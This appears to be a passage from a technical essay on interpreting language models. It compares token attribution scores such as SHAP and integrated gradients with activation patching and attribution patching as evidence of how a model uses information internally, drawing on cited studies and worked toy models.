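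After the correction, random scores had the lowest average Soft-NS on both models tested, Llama and Mistral. Corrected Soft-NC separated the methods less clearly, and random scores still beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan also found that the attribution methods beat random scores only when the program kept more than about half the words. This may mean the models need a lot of context, or that the methods rank the most important words badly.

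Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average Soft-NC on both models. On one model, its lead came from a single dataset, BoolQ, where the values were several times larger than elsewhere. Without BoolQ, three other methods had higher averages on that model. The test computed integrated gradients with only 16 points on the path, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and included no Shapley-based method.

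The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the test inputs are still unfamiliar to the model. Huang and Chan acknowledge that each one still has some embeddings set entirely to zero. They also describe a version of the test that freezes the attention weights at their original values. This separates the effect of the missing content from the effect of the model redirecting its attention, but it requires access to the model's internal states.

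### Training a model to recognize missing words

Steerling-8B, the diffusion model mentioned earlier, offers a different way to handle unfamiliar inputs. Madsen and colleagues released it with their definition of faithfulness. It learns by filling in masked tokens, so replacing a word with the mask tests it on the kind of input used in its training.

Madsen and colleagues continued this training when they taught Steerling-8B to follow instructions. They masked the user's prompt as well as the answer, whereas LLaDA, an earlier model of the same type, masks only the answer at that stage. They did this so that the model could still handle gaps in the prompt, which is the text people most want to score.

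Heavy masking lowered the model's scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. During the first stage of training, the typical share of masked tokens rose from 20% to 80%, and the scores declined in the second half. In a later comparison on the same data, the model scored 41.6% after training with evenly varied amounts of masking and 28.0% after training with heavy masking. The final training used varied amounts.

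Steerling-8B scores tokens using integrated gradients, with the mask embedding as the reference input. Madsen and colleagues illustrate the scores with one prompt, shading the tokens that contributed most to a passage of the answer. The four interpretability measures they report concern the model's concepts, not its token scores. For example, after instruction training, the concept module accounted for 89% of the size of the logits, counting concepts both with and without human labels. This figure does not show how well the token scores would do against random tokens in a test such as ICE.

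Training with masks supports validity, at least for inputs in which a mask replaces whole tokens, but it does not guarantee that integrated gradients scores match the effects of masking. Madsen and colleagues define a token's attribution as the change in the logit when a mask replaces that token, and integrated gradients computes something else. The error for "bad" in "not bad" could be just as large with a mask the model was trained on. One could measure the error by masking one token at a time and comparing the change in the logit with that token's score. This takes one run per token and one for the full prompt.

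A trained mask may also understate a token's importance. The model has learned to guess masked words from their context, so masking "France" in a prompt that mentions the Eiffel Tower may change little. The score would then reflect what "France" adds to the other words, and the model could have used "France" when it was present even if the score is low.

Even perfect agreement and validity would not reveal the mechanism. Models that use the Clock, the Pizza and the lookup table could all learn to handle masks and still get the same scores. The mask makes the comparison between a token's presence and absence meaningful to the model, but the score is still calculated from the model's outputs in those two cases.

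Steerling-8B's concept module, which sits between the transformer and the final step that produces the logits, does give some information about the model's internal states. Each logit is exactly the sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder. If a Texas concept contributed to "Austin", the module could show this, but it would not show how the transformer's layers got from "Dallas" to Texas. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit. They offer guarantees for particular kinds of attribution and do not claim that people can understand every neuron or attention head in the model.

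## Token scores and internal interventions as evidence of causal use

To find out which internal states carry a token's influence on the output, researchers have to change a state inside the model and run the rest of the computation from there.

### Total effects and effects through a component

Suppose a model is given the prompt "The capital of France is" and then the same prompt with "Italy" in place of "France". The target output Y is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If Y is 5 for the France prompt and −5 for the Italy prompt, the total effect of changing the country is the difference, 10. This total combines every route by which the country name can influence the answer.

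The effect through a component, or mediated effect, is the effect that changing the prompt has on the output by way of that component. If a is the original prompt, a′ is the changed prompt, and M(a′) is the value that component M takes on the changed prompt, then Y(a, M(a′)) is the output when the model reads the original prompt but the experimenter holds M at its value from the changed one.

total effect = Y(a) − Y(a′)

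effect through M = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

If holding one attention head at its "Italy" value lowers Y from 5 to 2, the effect through that head is 3. These definitions come from mediation analysis, a branch of causal statistics. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied it to language models to study gender bias, with individual neurons and attention heads as the mediators.

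A model makes causal use of information when its output depends on that information through an identified internal state. Changing the token must therefore change the state, and changing the state must change the output. A probe tests only whether a state carries the information. Setting a head's output to zero tests only whether the head affects the answer, which it might do without carrying anything about the country. Replacing the head's output with its value from the Italy prompt tests both conditions, because the two prompts differ only in the country.

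### How activation patching works

This kind of replacement is activation patching. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a base prompt and record the logit difference between two possible answers, LD(base).
2. Run it on a source prompt that differs from the base prompt in a controlled way. Record LD(source) and save the internal activations.
3. Run the base prompt again, but overwrite one activation, at a chosen layer and token position, with the saved value from the source prompt. The later layers then compute as usual.
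4. Record the new logit difference, LD(patched).

Researchers often report the result as a normalized logit difference:

[LD(patched) − LD(base)] / [LD(source) − LD(base)]

In the example, this is (2 − 5) / (−5 − 5) = 0.3. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means that changing this one state had as much effect as changing the word itself. Values can fall outside this range, and the values for different components need not add up to 1.

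Patching can go in either direction. Noising, as above, inserts a state from the changed prompt into a run on the original prompt to test whether the original state is necessary for the output. Denoising inserts a state from the original prompt into a run on the changed one to test whether that state is enough to restore the original answer.

Causal tracing is a well-known form of denoising. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, illustrates it with the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Researchers corrupt the model's information about the subject, then restore one internal state at a time to see which ones recover the answer. The results suggest that early MLP layers process the fact at the subject's position and that attention later carries it to the final token.

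The survey calls causal interventions the gold standard for locating a behavior inside a model, but notes that they take a lot of computation. A model with 96 heads and 12 MLPs needs 108 patched runs for each pair of prompts, and many more if the researcher tests each token position separately.

### Why a token score cannot show causal use

The argument has three premises:

1. A claim of causal use is about an internal state. It says that information affects the output through that state.
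2. To show this, an experimenter has to change the state while holding the input fixed. If the input changes too, the effect may have come through other states.
3. Computing a token score never involves such a change. Shapley methods alter the text and let every internal state respond. Gradient methods measure the response to small changes in the embeddings, again through every state at once.

It follows that a token score does not show causal use.

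The second premise has an exception when the information has only one possible route, because the total effect is then also the effect through that route. For instance, attention heads as a group are the only route from "France" to the final position, so if replacing the word changes the answer, at least one head must carry information from it. But the score doesn't identify which of the 96 heads do so, so the exception helps little in practice.

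The third premise also has borderline cases. Blocking attention to a token changes the model's internal computation without changing the text, but the resulting score still combines all the routes from that token. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) computes token scores by adding up the contributions of all internal paths from a token to the target logit. A researcher can identify the heads involved from the list of paths, which records the components each path goes through, but not from the total for each token alone.

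A more serious objection is that Shapley methods do intervene, and Janzing and colleagues rightly defend them on this ground. Each marginal contribution is the total effect of adding a token to a reduced text, so the scores are more than correlations. But these methods intervene on the input, so they provide evidence only about total effects.

Sometimes a user needs only the total effect, as when an employer checks whether applicants' first names change a model's ratings. The ratings affect applicants in the same way whichever attention head is responsible. Patching would be a less direct test, because it can create combinations of internal states that no application would produce.

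### Two toy models

Two toy models show how token scores and patching can disagree. In both, the input x is 1 when a token is present and 0 otherwise, and two internal states copy it, so h₁ = h₂ = x. One model outputs the difference between the states, and the other outputs the larger of the two. Resetting a state means setting it to 0 while x stays at 1.

| | Y = 3h₁ − 3h₂ | Y = max(h₁, h₂) |
|---|---|---|
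| Output when x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output when x = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Token score | 0 | 1 |
| Change in output when only h₁ is reset | −3 | 0 |
| Change in output when only h₂ is reset | +3 | 0 |
| Change in output when both are reset | 0 | −1 |

With only one token, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give it the full change in the output.

In the subtraction model, the score of 0 correctly describes the token's effect on the output, since adding the token changes nothing. But both states carry x, and the output depends strongly on each of them, even though their effects cancel. If further training weakened one route, so that Y = 3h₁ − 2h₂, the token's score would become 1. The normalized logit difference can't be used here because its denominator, the total effect, is zero, but the unnormalized changes of −3 and +3 reveal both routes.

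In the max model, the token score correctly shows that the token matters, but resetting either state alone suggests that neither state does, because each is sufficient by itself. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interventions on single components systematically miss such causes and that they are common in neural networks. Part of its evidence is that engineers can remove many of a network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, without much loss of performance.

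Denoising would find both states in the max model, because setting either one to 1 when x = 0 raises the output to 1. In a model that multiplies the states, Y = h₁ × h₂, denoising one state at a time would find neither, because setting just one of them to 1 when x = 0 has no effect. Noising would find both, since resetting either state lowers the output from 1 to 0. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same point with logic gates, where noising finds all the parts of an AND gate and denoising finds all the parts of an OR gate. A researcher who does not yet know the structure should try both.

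A null result from either a token score or an internal intervention is weak evidence against causal use, because effects can cancel and one state can compensate for another. Positive results are more informative, but unlike a nonzero token score, a nonzero patching effect identifies a particular internal state on which the output depends.

### Finding where a model interprets "so" and "yet"

Researchers can also use the two methods together. In *For What Reason?* (July 2026), Bhattacharyya and Wein studied how Llama 3 and Mistral distinguish a consequence from a contrast. The models had to fill the gap with "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam". Changing "so" to "yet" changes the right answer from "able" to "unable". Sentences about bad behavior, such as "She breaks rules", reverse this pattern, which prevents a model from relying on "so"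 or "yet" alone.

Bhattacharyya and Wein first computed SHAP scores for the tokens. With positive verbs, "so" pushed Llama towards "able" and "yet" pushed it towards "unable". With negative verbs, the directions reversed. The scores showed that the effect of the connecting word depends on the verb. Based on this result, they chose the position of "so" or "yet" for their internal experiments. They also chose the final token, based on earlier research rather than its score.

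They then patched activations at these two positions between sentences with "so" and sentences with "yet". (Their printed formula for the normalized logit difference has the base activation where the source activation belongs, so it would always give zero.) In Llama, replacing the attention output at the connecting word changed the answer in early to middle layers, and replacing it at the final token changed the answer in somewhat later layers. Replacing individual MLP outputs had little effect at either position.

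When Bhattacharyya and Wein replaced a layer's full output at the final token with the output from the source prompt, the answer flipped from about layer 15 of 32 onward. The model computes its logits from the last layer's output at this position, so replacing that output must produce the source prompt's answer. The earlier flip suggests that the information needed to choose between "able" and "unable" has reached the final token by about layer 15. They conclude that the early layers interpret the connecting word, the middle layers determine the answer, and most later layers pass it on.

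SHAP helped in practice by narrowing the search. A sentence of 25 tokens in a model with 32 layers has 800 combinations of position and layer, and choosing two positions reduces this to 64. But "so" and "yet" were an obvious choice anyway, since they are the words that differ between the paired sentences. SHAP gave no information about layers, and the answer was settled at a position it had not selected. Patching showed which layers mattered and where the answer was settled, but only for the positions tested. The information may also pass through the words in between, which the researchers did not patch.

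Pramanik and colleagues checked more directly whether token scores are a good guide to where to patch. They patched the highest-scoring tokens' contributions to the final prediction and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. HETA's scores agreed with these effects better than plain token gradients did and, oddly, better than a ranking based on causal tracing, which itself comes from interventions.

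### Attribution patching

Patching every component separately is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects with gradients. This is attribution patching. If h is an activation, the estimated effect of replacing its base value with its source value is

(h_source − h_base) · ∂Y/∂h

where the program computes the gradient on the base prompt. This is much like gradient times input, but for an internal state instead of an embedding. Backpropagation computes the gradients of all the internal states on its way to the tokens anyway, so one backward pass gives an estimate for every component. Two forward passes supply the activations.

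The estimate is exact if the output changes at a constant rate with the activation, as in the subtraction model above. Otherwise it can be wrong. Suppose the output is the square of an activation that goes from 1 to 2. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimated effect is 2, but the true effect is 4 − 1 = 3.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured these errors in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. In GPT-2, a head that detects the repeated name ranked 7th of all heads by actual patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4.

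Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change, not from the component being patched. Their remedy adds a second-derivative term, which in the example of the square is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1 and corrects the estimate exactly. In Gemma-2-2B on a number-comparison task, it reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. It can also overshoot, as on the name task in Pythia-410M, where the error rose from 22% to 47%. Dividing the change into five smaller steps brought that error down to 18%. For factual sentences, where the original errors were 42% to 69%, even the five-step version left errors of 32% to 64%.

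A few real patches can also improve the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They measured a small sample of components exactly and shifted the other estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this gave errors 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

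The reliability of attribution patching varies greatly between models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared it with actual patching in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for example by substituting synonyms, swapping "left" and "right", or deleting the text. The target output was the error in the model's predicted movement relative to a recorded demonstration.

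The effects estimated by attribution patching had a correlation of 0.946 with the actual effects in GR00T, but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. For reversed directions in π0.5, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any alteration, but the actual effect was negative. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation from 0.10 to 0.25, which was still not statistically significant. Testing attribution patching only on GR00T would not have revealed these errors in π0.5.

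A different shortcut poorly predicted the effects of patching in reward models, which rate chatbots' answers during training. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (April 2026) calculated each component's direct share of the rating without gradients. This is possible because the final internal state is a sum of contributions from all the components, and the model's last step is linear. Nadaf compared the sizes of these shares with the effects of patching for 64 attention and MLP components. The rank correlations averaged −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other.

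In one example, the MLP in the last layer had the largest direct share, but the MLP in the first layer had by far the largest patching effect. A direct share leaves out everything a component contributes by influencing later components, which may be most of what an early layer does. Nadaf also suggests that other components compensate when a late MLP changes, but this can't explain the result for the last MLP, since no component comes after it.

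The evidence is limited because each correlation comes from a single pair of answers. Nadaf also swapped activations between answers with different wording, so a state computed for one word could end up at the position of another. This may have exaggerated the effects of the early layers. The study still gives a reason not to treat a component's share of an output as the effect of changing it, though it does not test attribution patching.

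Applying SHAP to internal states does not solve the problem either. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) decomposed GPT-2's activations in one layer into 32,768 features and trained probes on those features to predict the sentiment of film reviews. They used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to a probe's prediction. They then changed the features in GPT-2 itself and measured the effect on the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

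The sizes of the SHAP scores correlated only weakly with the sizes of the measured effects (0.26 to 0.28, depending on the probe), and the correlation for signed effects was not significantly different from zero. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with each other much better (0.42 to 0.80), so agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that they are right about causes. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the scores explain the probe, which can rely on features that GPT-2 does not use for its own predictions.

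### What single patches miss

Actual patching has limits of its own, which Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analyzed in June 2026. They show that noising and denoising measure different quantities:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

interaction = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. It resembles the interaction between "not" and "bad", except that it is between a component and the routes around it. Transformers always have such routes, because each layer adds to the list of numbers at a position instead of replacing it. The table below gives the values for h₁ in the toy models.

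| Model | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 3h₁ − 3h₂ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Y = max(h₁, h₂) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Y = h₁ × h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the rest of the network responds linearly. Otherwise its possible size depends on how strongly the output curves and on how far the change of prompt moves both the component and the routes around it. Prompts that are nearly identical should therefore cause less trouble. Their rankings of attention heads by noising and by denoising support this:

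| Task and change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Repeated name, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, one pronoun changed | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Repeated name, replaced by names that do not repeat | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Repeated name, replaced by names that do not repeat | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
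| Comparison of two numbers | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the task with the repeated name, GPT-2 small has "name mover" heads that copy the correct name to the output, and an earlier study had found backup heads that behave similarly. The most important name mover ranked 1st by denoising, with an effect of 2.58, but 12th by noising, with an effect of only 0.29. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising, out of 144 heads. A researcher who patched one head at a time by noising and kept only the top-ranked heads could easily have overlooked most of them.

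Denoising misses other heads. Nine heads help detect that a name is repeated, and their output is useful only if later heads respond to it. Noising ranked all nine among the top 26 heads, but denoising ranked only one of them that high.

Some backup heads are visible only when the experimenter disables several heads together. One backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after Vaidvanathan and colleagues disabled the name movers. Disabling the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The other heads help while those 26 are working but push towards the wrong name when the 26 are disabled.

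Testing every combination of components would settle such cases, but *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes 2ⁿ runs for n components. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 2 × 10⁴³ runs. The paper's method instead learns an ordering of the components. During training, it repeatedly picks a number k, keeps roughly the top k components and replaces the rest with their values from another prompt, then adjusts the ordering to preserve the original behavior. This accounts for interactions between components without testing every combination, but the method does not report those interactions separately.

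Patching results also depend on the source prompt, much as token scores depend on the reference input. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped the two names in the source prompt but kept the repetition, most of the heads that help detect repetition dropped out of the top 26. Patching can also create an internal state that the model would never produce on its own, a problem similar to that of unfamiliar inputs.

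### When token scores are the weaker evidence

Token scores are weaker evidence than internal interventions of how a model uses information internally, such as whether the name of a state helps it find a capital city. The Dallas experiment changed an internal state directly, whereas token scores measure total effects, even with better estimates or more prompts. A token score can suggest where to begin such an experiment, but it can't predict the result.

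For questions about the text, such as whether changing a word would change the answer, a token score is more relevant than a patch, and running the model with the new word is better than either. In the subtraction model, someone who had only the patching results would expect the token to matter, but adding or removing it never changes the output.

Neither method usually provides enough evidence to show that a model does not use some information at all. If an auditor finds a score of zero for the words that reveal an applicant's sex, two internal effects may be canceling on that application, and they might not cancel on the next one. If the auditor patches a single head and finds no effect, another head may be supplying the same information. A convincing negative result would require changing the words in many applications and patching groups of components together.
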